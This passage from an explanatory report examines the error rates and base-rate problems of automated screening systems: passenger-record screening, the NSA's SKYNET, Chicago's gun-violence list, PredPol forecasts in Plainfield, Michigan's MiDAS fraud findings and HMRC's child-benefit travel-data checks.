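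The 2024 figures were similar, with 207,409 automatic hits, about 90,000 passed on and 10,426 actions against people. Austria's early results were far worse. *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, published by epicenter.works, a digital rights group that opposes the system, reports that the Austrian office had received 7.6 million records by mid-May 2019 and was getting about 490 hits a day. It had confirmed 51 matches, and airport staff had intervened in 30 cases. If hits came in at that rate from the start of March, when processing began, staff had checked more than 36,000 and confirmed about one in 700. Austria's system was new, and the two countries may count hits differently, but the gap is a reason not to treat one country's precision as typical.

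Germany can check every hit because there are few enough of them. The data centre has 100 staff posts, which works out to about 2,500 hits a year per post. If the software flagged 1% of passengers, the same staff would have about 1.8 million hits to examine, seven times as many as now.

### SKYNET and 55 million Pakistani phones

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried a more ambitious kind of pattern screening in Pakistan to find the couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. The NSA's *SKYNET*, a set of secret slides leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, describes how the agency tried to identify them from phone metadata, the records of when, where and with whom a phone connects. The slides date from June 2012, so they are evidence about an older kind of machine learning.

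The agency scored about 55 million "selectors", meaning identifiers such as phone numbers and SIM cards, that it had seen in Pakistan but not outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. One person can use several SIM cards, so 55 million selectors does not mean 55 million people. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* pointed out that the selectors also did not cover the whole country, which had more than 180 million citizens. A second NSA presentation lists some of the behaviour the system looked for, such as repeatedly visiting places of interest, frequently changing SIM cards, and using a phone only to receive calls.

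The NSA trained and tested the system using seven known courier phones. For each of the seven, it trained a classifier on the other six and on random Pakistani phones, then checked how highly the classifier scored the one left out. The analysts assumed that all the random phones, 100,000 of them in the main test, belonged to innocent people. This assumption introduces little error because so few people in the population are couriers.

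The analysts reported the false-positive rate at the threshold where the system missed half the couriers. Their first method compared each phone with an average of the known couriers. They then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and finally gave it more examples to learn from. Applying each rate to all 55 million phones gives the number of innocent ones the system would flag:

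| Method | False-positive rate | Innocent phones flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the average courier | 20% | 11,000,000 |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The last method is much better than the first, but its flags are still unreliable. If 100 courier phones were in use, the best version would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 phones belonging to innocent people, a precision of about 1%. Half its flags would be correct only if there were 8,800 courier phones in Pakistan.

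Both error rates are estimated from very few cases. With seven test cases, missing "half" means finding three or four. Finding four out of seven is consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 18% to 90%, and even that range assumes that couriers still unknown to the NSA behaved like the ones it knew. A false-positive rate of 0.008% among 100,000 phones means about eight phones. Given sampling error alone, the true number of innocent phones flagged across the whole population could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700.

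The extra training examples were weak too. Analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The owners were not necessarily confirmed couriers. Because the analysts chose phones whose movements looked suspicious to them, the classifier may partly have learned the analysts' idea of a courier.

The slides include one test on the full 55 million. Among the 100 highest-scoring phones, six were already "tasked", meaning the NSA had marked them for surveillance. Random selection would have found 0.13 on average, so the scores did better than chance. The other 94 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or innocent people, and the agency's existing surveillance targets weren't proven terrorists either.

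One high score belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides labelled him a member of a terrorist group, which he has denied "absolutely", according to Spyscape's *SKYNET*. A reporter who covers militants travels to the places where they live, so his phone metadata would resemble a courier's, and collecting more of it wouldn't correct the error.

In 2016 critics also suggested that SKYNET might have led to the killing of thousands of innocent people. The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) repeated that claim from the news site Ars Technica, along with the data scientist Patrick Ball's description of the NSA's method as "ridiculously optimistic". The criticism of the statistics is sound, but the slides don't support the claim about killings. They label the results preliminary, and they omit what threshold the agency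 used in practice, if any, and what happened to people with high scores. The second presentation includes a stage called "analytic triage", which suggests that people examined the output. The Reasoner article acknowledged that the documents might be only a fragment of the story, and Popular Science noted that the NSA could since have refined or abandoned the system.

### Why the error rates stay unknown

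Secrecy is part of the reason. The US government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the watchlist, because knowing could help a terrorist avoid detection or destroy evidence. The policy also keeps innocent people from learning that there is an error to correct. GAO had to omit figures on encounters with listed people from its audit of how local police use the watchlist, because the FBI considered the figures sensitive.

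Even if agencies published everything, sensitivity would be almost impossible to measure, because there are so few confirmed terrorists to test a system on. The NSA, for example, had only seven phones to work with. An airport programme may go for years without an attacker among its passengers, so nobody can say what share of attackers it would catch.

There is also no reliable way to clear people whom a system wrongly flags. A passenger who does nothing unusual while an air marshal watches may be harmless or may be planning something for another day. The watchlist standard covers intentions as well as actions, and years of innocent behaviour can't disprove an intention. Without findings of innocence, an agency can't count its false positives, so it can report a low number of known errors in good faith.

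The agencies' main defence is that a flag leads only to further checks. Federal officials have said that not everyone on the American watchlist is a known terrorist, and agencies use it to help decide whom to search or question. On this view, low precision is tolerable for the same reason as in card-fraud detection, where a false alarm leads only to a phone call. The argument is strongest for Germany, where staff dismissed 59% of the automatic hits before passing any on to border authorities.

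It is weaker for the American list, because an airport search can show that a passenger has no bomb but not that the passenger isn't a terrorist. A passenger who passes the search stays on the list and goes through it again on the next flight. Police who stop a listed driver for a traffic offence are told to approach with caution.

The defence fails completely for the No Fly List, where the flag itself stops the person from travelling. Americans who have been refused boarding can ask to be told whether they are on the list and, where possible, why. GAO counted nine who did so between December 2021 and September 2023. By the end of that period, officials had moved one to a less severe list, and the other eight cases were still open.

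## Predictive policing in Chicago and Plainfield

Forecasts of ordinary crime are easier to check than terrorism watchlists, because shootings and burglaries happen often enough to compare with the forecasts. Predictive policing uses records of past crime to estimate where the next offences will happen or who will be involved. Chicago's police scored people, while Plainfield, New Jersey, paid for software that scored places. Both systems applied fairly simple statistics to police records, so their error rates can't be used to estimate a language model's. But any method can go wrong by learning from records that its own flags helped to create.

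### Chicago's list of 426 people

The Chicago Police Department wanted its Strategic Subject List to identify the people most at risk of gun violence, as victims or shooters. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the first version for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016).

That version had only two inputs, and neither measured violence by the person being scored. The first was the number of people arrested with that person who later became homicide victims. The second was the number of such victims among the associates of that person's associates. Links went back five years, with recent ones counting for more, and the score rose increasingly fast as links accumulated. For people with many links, the formula gave odds of being murdered thousands of times those of the general public. The evaluators suspected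 that the steepening curve had produced these figures, and the model's highest score was "500+".

In March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list. It had planned to take the 20 highest scorers in each of 22 police districts and everyone who scored 500 or more, but headquarters staff changed the selection based on their own intelligence. District commanders received the names with almost no instructions, and most told their officers to contact the people named. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes one such contact, in which a commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent record, and warned him not to commit any more crimes.

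A proper experiment would have required choosing people for the list at random, which the police refused to do. The RAND team instead compared the people on the list with 17,754 people who weren't on it but had been arrested and had at least one link to a homicide victim. They weighted this second group to resemble the listed people in age, criminal record and risk score, which reduced it to the equivalent of 273 people, and adjusted for the differences that remained. They followed both groups for a year.

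Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's chance of being shot or murdered. Homicides in the city were already falling, and the list did not speed up the decline. The only significant difference in gun violence was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely as a matched group to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group.

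The police department's explanation was that officers searched the list for suspects after a shooting. The evaluators found this more likely than the alternative, that police attention had driven listed people to violence, but they couldn't rule that out. If the department was right, searching the list may have helped solve shootings, but it also made the ground truth less reliable. An arrest counted as evidence of involvement in gun violence, and being on the list made an arrest more likely.

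### Fifty times the average risk

Chicago had 405 homicides in the year after the list came out. The RAND figures show where the victims came from:

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Other arrestees linked to a homicide victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.36% |
| Other arrestees with no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| Residents with no criminal record | almost 2 million | 85 | 0.004% |

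Across all four groups, about 0.014% of people died by homicide, so the rate on the list was roughly 50 times the average. Saunders and colleagues give a ratio of 233 because they compare the list with residents who had no criminal record. On either measure the listed people were in unusual danger, but the average risk is so small that 423 of the 426 were not murdered that year. For half the people on a list to be murdered within a year, their risk would have to be about 3,500 times the city's average.

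The list also missed 402 of the 405 victims. Most victims came from the large group of arrestees with no link to an earlier homicide, whose individual risk was only about twice the average. It is also unclear whether the selection predicted victims much better than the links alone. If the 426 had died at the same rate as the other linked arrestees, one or two deaths would have been typical, and three or more would have occurred by chance about one time in five.

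The system looks better if one also counts people who were shot, or who were arrested for a shooting or murder. By that standard, 29 of the 426 people (6.8%) were involved in gun violence within the year, and 397 were not. A year is a short period to judge by, and if the yearly risk stayed at 6.8%, about half the people on the list would be involved within ten years. The real share would probably be lower, because violence declines with age.

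Later versions may have done much better. According to the model's developers, 29% of the 400 highest-scoring people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, though some of that 29% may have been arrested partly because they were on the list. A rate that high may justify offering someone a job or counselling, but not treating them as a suspect.

### From 426 people to 400,000

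The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that, by its fifth version, the list's model used a person's age at their latest arrest, how many times they had been shot or assaulted, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, any gang affiliation, and whether their involvement in crime was rising. By then, the department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score.

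The model was supposed to predict victims too, but it could not score a person who had been shot and never arrested, even though it could score someone arrested for speeding. It also treated every arrest as if the person had committed the offence, even when prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted them.

The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. A person could stay out of trouble for more than two years without lowering their score, and people arrested for the first time in that period had no score. Some records showed criminal activity after the person's date of death, although such errors affected only a small percentage of people.

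Officers also misread the list. One commander estimated that about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but in the department's data, 16% were confirmed members. The county sheriff had access to the scores, and prosecutors and the mayor's office received some, although police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency could see them. Under a department order, people whom officers had visited because of their score could face harsher charges if arrested again.

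Nobody evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its study of the first version, the department replied that it was already using the fifth. The department shut the programme down in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop the models.

### Plainfield's 80 predictions a day

Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold software that predicted where crimes would happen. Its model came from the study of earthquakes. Each recorded crime raised the predicted rate nearby, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely, and the effect faded with time. The software used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and marked boxes of about 500 by 500 feet on a map for officers to visit.

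The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared Geolitica's predictions for Plainfield with the city's crime reports from 25 February to 18 December 2018. Geolitica says that patrols deter crime, so a prediction might fail because an officer turned up. The reporters therefore removed the 129 of 23,760 predictions whose areas officers had visited, leaving 23,631.

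The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted place during the predicted police shift, which lasted a little over 11 hours. To allow for imprecise addresses, the analysis enlarged each box to 600 by 600 feet. Even under these generous criteria, fewer than 100 predictions, or less than 0.5%, matched a reported crime.

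| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Share that matched a crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes predicted | 20 | 8 |

Much of this failure resulted from the number of predictions. The software made 80 a day, but Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in the whole period, or just over one a day. Even if each crime had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.4%. When the police department in Elgin, Illinois, complained about the software, the company warned that it might not be very effective in places with little crime.

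Comparing the software with chance is a fairer test. About six in 1,000 of its robbery and assault predictions were right. If those crimes had happened evenly around the clock and across the roughly 360 locations covered, fewer than one in 1,000 random predictions would have been right. The Markup's conclusion that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" therefore seems too harsh for those crimes. The software's burglary predictions did barely better than random ones. Beating random guesses is easy, though, because crime clusters on a few streets. Officers in Elgin said they could make similar predictions from experience.

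The crime reports used to check the predictions are incomplete, because victims report fewer than half of violent and property crimes to the police. If the software predicted unreported crimes equally well, its overall success rate would roughly double, to about 1% at most. Counting a prediction as correct when any type of crime followed raises the success rate to 18%, but then a fraud report could confirm a burglary prediction.

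Geolitica did not respond to this analysis. It had objected to an earlier one, *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (Sankin, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021), which found that the software sent police disproportionately to poorer, black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 places. The company called the reporters' data "incomplete" and "erroneous". It said at least 20 departments' files included predictions made after their contracts ended, and one department had entered some shifts twice. The reporters had already excluded the out-of-contract predictions, and the company never explained what was missing. The duplicated shifts could have distorted the 2021 counts for one department, but they would make little difference to a success rate like Plainfield's, because duplicates add correct and incorrect predictions in about the same proportion.

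The deterrence argument would matter more if officers had patrolled the boxes without recording it. A former Plainfield sergeant, quoted on Geolitica's website, said he trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. But the department told The Markup that it had never used the software to direct patrols, and that the 129 recorded visits were coincidental.

A wrong prediction about a place also does less harm than a wrong accusation. An officer sent to a quiet street loses a few minutes. But David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by two of the company's founders, called such errors destructive: "If you send the police somewhere, bad things could happen there."

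### When flags create their own evidence

Police find some offences only because they are there to see them. If a system flags a neighbourhood and officers go there, they record more offences, and the system then treats those records as evidence that the flag was right.

Suppose neighbourhoods A and B each have 100 offences a month. By chance, the police records start with 12 offences in A and 10 in B. The software sends the only patrol to whichever neighbourhood has more recorded offences, and the patrol finds 10 offences a month wherever it goes.

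| Recorded offences | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 10 |
| After one month | 22 | 10 |
| After a year | 132 | 10 |
| After a year, if residents of each also report five a month | 192 | 70 |

After a year, A appears to have 13 times as much crime as B, although the two are identical. Reports from residents reduce the ratio to less than three but do not eliminate the gap. Every record is accurate, so checking the records for mistakes would not reveal the problem. An AI agent that learned from case files would have the same problem if its own earlier flags had prompted the investigations.

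*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses a rule that sends an officer to each area with a probability equal to that area's share of the records. If two areas have the same amount of crime and only patrols add records, the split of patrols between them settles at a random value that depends on the starting records and chance early on, instead of becoming even.

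If a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, the right share of patrols for B is 52.4%. But if B gets 60% of the patrols, it produces 62.3% of the new records (0.6 × 11 / (0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 10)). B's share of new records is always larger than its share of patrols, so if patrols are assigned in proportion to records, B gets all of them in the long run. With rates this close, if each area starts with ten records and none ever expires, it would typically take hundreds of billions of records for B to get 90% of the patrols. In any real city, early luck would matter far more than this slow drift.

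The drift is faster when the gap is wider and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, where the busier one should have received 56.7% of patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was receiving all of them. Giving half the weight to residents' reports reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

They also proposed discarding some of the offences that patrols discover, in proportion to how likely the patrol was to be there. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the system ignores 90% of what they find in A. In the simulations, this brought the patrols back to roughly the right split. The correction assumes that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate in both areas, which may not be true of real police data.

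In 2010, Oakland police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although health surveys suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on real Oakland records and found that it would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, the forecasts became steadily more concentrated in the areas already targeted.

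PredPol replied that it did not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. Sankin and colleagues later found four clients that used the software to predict drug crimes. The company also said its data came from victims, who usually report burglaries and stolen cars themselves. That should weaken the feedback loop for those crimes, though police and experts said the data included incidents reported by officers. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that victims' reports are also uneven, because some communities report more crime than others.

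Both studies of the feedback loop are simulations, and evidence from cities that used the software is weaker. The Markup (2021) found that in 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. If police ignored the predictions, the predictions could not have skewed the data used to make later ones. The Markup also describes research in Los Angeles by PredPol's founders, who said that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose the locations. This suggests the software was no worse than the analysts, who may have had the same bias.

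### Field trials

Predictions that are usually wrong can still reduce crime if they send patrols to places where crime is more likely. Mohler and colleagues (2015), who included PredPol's developers, tested this in the field by comparing the aftershock model with crime analysts. The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. Patrols that followed the model reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols that followed the analysts had no significant effect.

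By contrast, in RAND's experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, crime fell no more when police used predictions of property crime for individual blocks than when they used ordinary maps of crime hot spots (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*). The evaluators could not tell whether the predictions were useless, the trial was too small to detect a benefit, or some districts hadn't carried out the programme properly.

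The positive result came from people with a stake in the product, so it needed independent confirmation, which the Shreveport trial did not provide. But the two trials used different models and police tactics, so the second doesn't refute the first. Neither contradicts the Plainfield figures. A patrol can deter burglars on a street where the chance of a burglary that day is one in 1,000, but the effect will show up only in the total across many streets. Chicago's list had no comparable benefit to offset its false alarms.

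### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime prediction code. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to forecasts about places or to tools that support a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

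Britain has continued trying to predict individual behaviour. In April 2025, Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* revealed the Homicide Prediction Project, for which Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Statewatch said the data covered victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects, but officials said they had used only data on people with at least one conviction, according to GB News' *Labour working on 'dystopian murder prediction tool' to identify killers*. The ministry expected information about mental health, addiction and self-harm to have "significant predictive power".

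The Ministry of Justice (2023) said the work was research and would not affect how the justice system treated any individual, but its internal documents mention "future operationalisation". The Ministry of Justice (2024) told Statewatch that it had carried out no internal reviews of the project. In December 2025 it published what appears to be the result, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (2025), by Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues. The study examines whether new algorithms, or more data from prisons, probation and the police, could improve predictions of serious violence.

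Restricting screening to people on probation raises the base rate, but homicide is still rare among them. Suppose 50 people in a group of 500,000 will kill someone in the coming year. A model that picked out people at 50 times the group's average risk, about what Chicago's list achieved for victims, would be wrong about 199 of every 200 people it flagged. *Can we predict domestic homicide?*, published in Police Professional, found that accurately predicting who will try to kill a partner is almost impossible with the risk assessments that police and family violence services rely on.

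Since 2001, England and Wales have used a broader prediction tool, the Offender Assessment System, to estimate the risk that people in prison or on probation will reoffend. It scores more than 1,300 people a day, and the government planned to replace it in 2026, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. Reoffending is far more common than homicide, so at the same error rates, a smaller share of the people this tool flags would be flagged wrongly. But the scores inform sentencing and release decisions, and official research published in 2015 found them less accurate for black offenders than for white ones.

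## Benefit fraud detection in Michigan and Britain

Wrongly paid benefits are far more common than murders, so if a system that looks for them is as accurate as Chicago's list was, a smaller share of the people it flags will be flagged wrongly. Benefit agencies also hold wage, tax and travel records that they can compare with what claimants have reported. But two records can disagree for many innocent reasons, and if an agency stops payments before it finds the reason, the claimant has to find it.

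Michigan's unemployment agency and Britain's tax authority both used fixed rules to match records, so their error rates don't carry over to language models. But an AI agent that screened benefit claims would probably work from the same kinds of records, and its operator would have to decide what happens to a claimant whose claim has been flagged but not yet checked.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into a fraud finding

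From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud among people claiming unemployment benefits and to set their penalties. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, traces the program to the state's financial problems after the 2008 crisis. By 2010 the unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and the state auditor found that the agency had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

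Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment that the claimant caused by intentionally misstating or leaving out something important. MiDAS looked for the overpayment first. According to a federal court opinion in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, it compared the income reported for each quarter with the claimant's benefit record. If the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. One question, quoted in *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, asked whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information.

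Certain answers on the questionnaire led automatically to a finding of fraud. Failing to return it did too, according to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a Sixth Circuit appeal ruling in the same dispute. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then rules. Staff could carry out any stage except generating the questionnaire, but a case could also go from mismatch to penalty without anyone reading the file.

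The comparison of incomes was seriously flawed. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. A woman might earn $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other seven. Her employer correctly reports $6,000. Averaged over the quarter, that is about $460 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in each of the seven weeks when she truthfully reported none.

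People who lose a job normally work for part of a quarter and claim benefits for the rest. For them, the averaged figure shows a mismatch whether or not they are honest, so the mismatch has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and provides almost no evidence of fraud.

An unanswered questionnaire is weak evidence too. If 60% of fraudsters and 50% of honest people failed to reply, silence would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) describes one innocent reason for not replying. Teddy Broe said he had missed the agency's messages because they went to his online benefits account, which he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency charged him more than $8,000 in penalties and interest and took his tax refunds before deciding in his favour.

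Replying on time didn't guarantee a quick correction. Grant Bauserman, for whom the case is named, received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested before the deadline. The agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing.

### How many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong

The best-known result comes from the first stage of the state's review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged. It found no fraud in 20,965 (93%) of the re-examined cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer had handled these cases alone.

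The final results came in August 2017, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover people who received a fraud penalty and didn't appeal:

| How the agency reached its finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |
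| All | 62,784 | 70% | 30% |

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), which the agency published in May 2017, estimated that about 40,000 people had cases under review, including people the agency had accused correctly. Accounts such as Carr's often give this as the number of people MiDAS wrongly accused and cite it alongside the 93% figure. That figure is not the reversal rate for all the computer's findings, which is 85%. If the 40,195 cases include all of the first 22,427, the state reversed about 74% of the rest.

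If the review was right, the share of fraud findings it upheld is the system's precision, which was about 15% for findings the computer made alone. The false-positive rate is unknown because the state's figures don't include the number of honest claimants whom MiDAS checked and cleared.

A reversal means that the state withdrew its finding of fraud, but the claimant may still not have been owed the money. According to the agency, most of the people whose findings it reversed had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended to cheat. MiDAS was therefore better at detecting overpayments than the 15% figure suggests. But the agency was using it to accuse people of fraud, and a mismatch in wages doesn't show whether someone intended to cheat.

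Some reversals also reflect missing evidence. Reviewers reversed findings that depended on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and the agency said it was often hard to persuade employers to do so. A few of those claimants may have been working while claiming benefits. But the agency was reviewing its own decisions, which gave it a reason to uphold doubtful findings.

Findings that involved an investigator were wrong much less often, though their 44% error rate is still very high for accusations of fraud. The cases that went to investigators may have differed from the rest, so the comparison doesn't prove that investigators reduced errors. "Staff involvement" could also mean very little, since the federal court noted that the only sign of it was an edit to the file.

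The May 2017 figures help to explain why human involvement didn't remove more of the errors. The agency had reviewed the first 14,454 cases in the group with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged wages, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. Staff who accepted the averages made the same mistake as the program, so their errors were correlated. In another 15% of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new that changed its decision. It could have tried to contact these claimants before accusing them.

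Few of the accused appealed. Appeals settled 4,955 fraud cases from the period, while 62,784 went unappealed. The state later reversed about 44,000 of the unappealed findings. An agency that judged its accuracy by the number of appeals would have missed nearly all of these errors.

### Penalties and the settlement

Michigan charged quadruple penalties, the highest in the country, according to GovTech. The agency collected the money by taking people's tax refunds and part of their wages. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the fund holding penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. It also reports that legislators had just taken $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget. Carr describes claimants who lost their homes or went bankrupt.

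The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its spokesman said in 2016 that trained staff now investigated every case and contacted the claimant or employer if they needed more information. A federal court agreement, announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), made the reforms binding.

By August 2017, Michigan was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WKAR (2017) reported. Many of those cleared got no refund because the agency had never collected anything from them. In the partial results from May, the agency owed refunds in only 13% of the cases it had reversed.

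Refunds didn't compensate people for a repossessed car or a foreclosed house. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that claimants could sue the state for damages over violations of their constitutional right to due process. In January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman filed the case, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

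Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019 the government took people's annual earnings from tax records, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the earnings they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight. The government demanded repayment unless people could disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful, and it later refunded hundreds of thousands of people. The rule itself was wrong for people whose earnings varied during the year, so repeating the calculation would have flagged the same people again.

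### Looking for British parents who had moved abroad

Britain pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents don't have to reconfirm that they qualify until a child turns 16, so a family that moves abroad without telling anyone may keep receiving money for years. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, decided to use airline records to look for these families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by Britain's public spending watchdog, covers the scheme from its pilot to its relaunch.

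HMRC gave claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office compared them with the details that airlines collect before a flight, and told HMRC which claimants seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

Airline data show who planned to fly, and Britain doesn't collect border records of people leaving. A parent who cancelled a trip at the last minute could therefore look like someone who had left and never returned. A parent who flew to France and returned by ferry could look the same, because the scheme used only flight data. The Home Office warned HMRC that the records couldn't establish where a person lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

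In the pilot, from March to December 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches, and HMRC dropped 79 of them for reasons such as the claimant's death. Experienced staff then searched the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain, and removed another 527. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, stopped their payments at once and asked for proof of residence.

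HMRC found 61% of those claimants ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that the full scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the minimum of £3 the government normally expects.

### What changed in the rollout

The scheme that HMRC launched in August 2025 differed from the one it had tested. HMRC's experienced staff weren't yet available, so it used temporary workers. HMRC thought these workers couldn't make the judgments that reading payroll records requires, such as whether a payment is a wage or a pension. At a workshop that May, staff had moved the payroll check from the start of the process to the end, after payments had stopped. Nobody formally assessed how this would affect eligible families.

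HMRC had also learned from the pilot that it needed more information about people who might still qualify under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU. Everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area now received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, even if the agreement had nothing to do with them. HMRC hadn't tested the letter, and believes most of the people it contacted received one.

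The third change was accidental, and HMRC noticed it only after the launch. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout used five years of travel data. A longer period includes more trips that might lack a return record, and more people who really did live abroad but have since come home. Some of the claims under investigation were for children born after the supposed absence.

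By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office compared the outcomes in April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |

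Altogether, 14,156 matches in the rollout, or 59%, involved people who were eligible or whom the payroll check removed. If HMRC had first run even its later, simplified payroll check, it could have spared 5,327 of them a suspension. HMRC would then have found an ineligible claimant in about 49% of the remaining enquiries, compared with 61% in the pilot, so the missing check explains only part of the decline.

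HMRC attributes the decline to another change. After the problems emerged, it began letting people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they still lived in Britain. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. If so, some of the claimants counted as eligible might have failed the pilot's checks.

The count of ineligible claimants is also uncertain, because HMRC ended the payments of people who didn't reply. A family that has emigrated may well ignore HMRC's letter, so failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan. But a parent who can't face 73 questions may ignore it too, and the published outcomes don't separate people who didn't reply from those whose evidence HMRC found insufficient.

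### A false-positive rate of 0.2% or 1%

About 14,000 wrong matches among 6.9 million families is a false-positive rate of roughly 0.2%, yet 59% of the people flagged were flagged by mistake.

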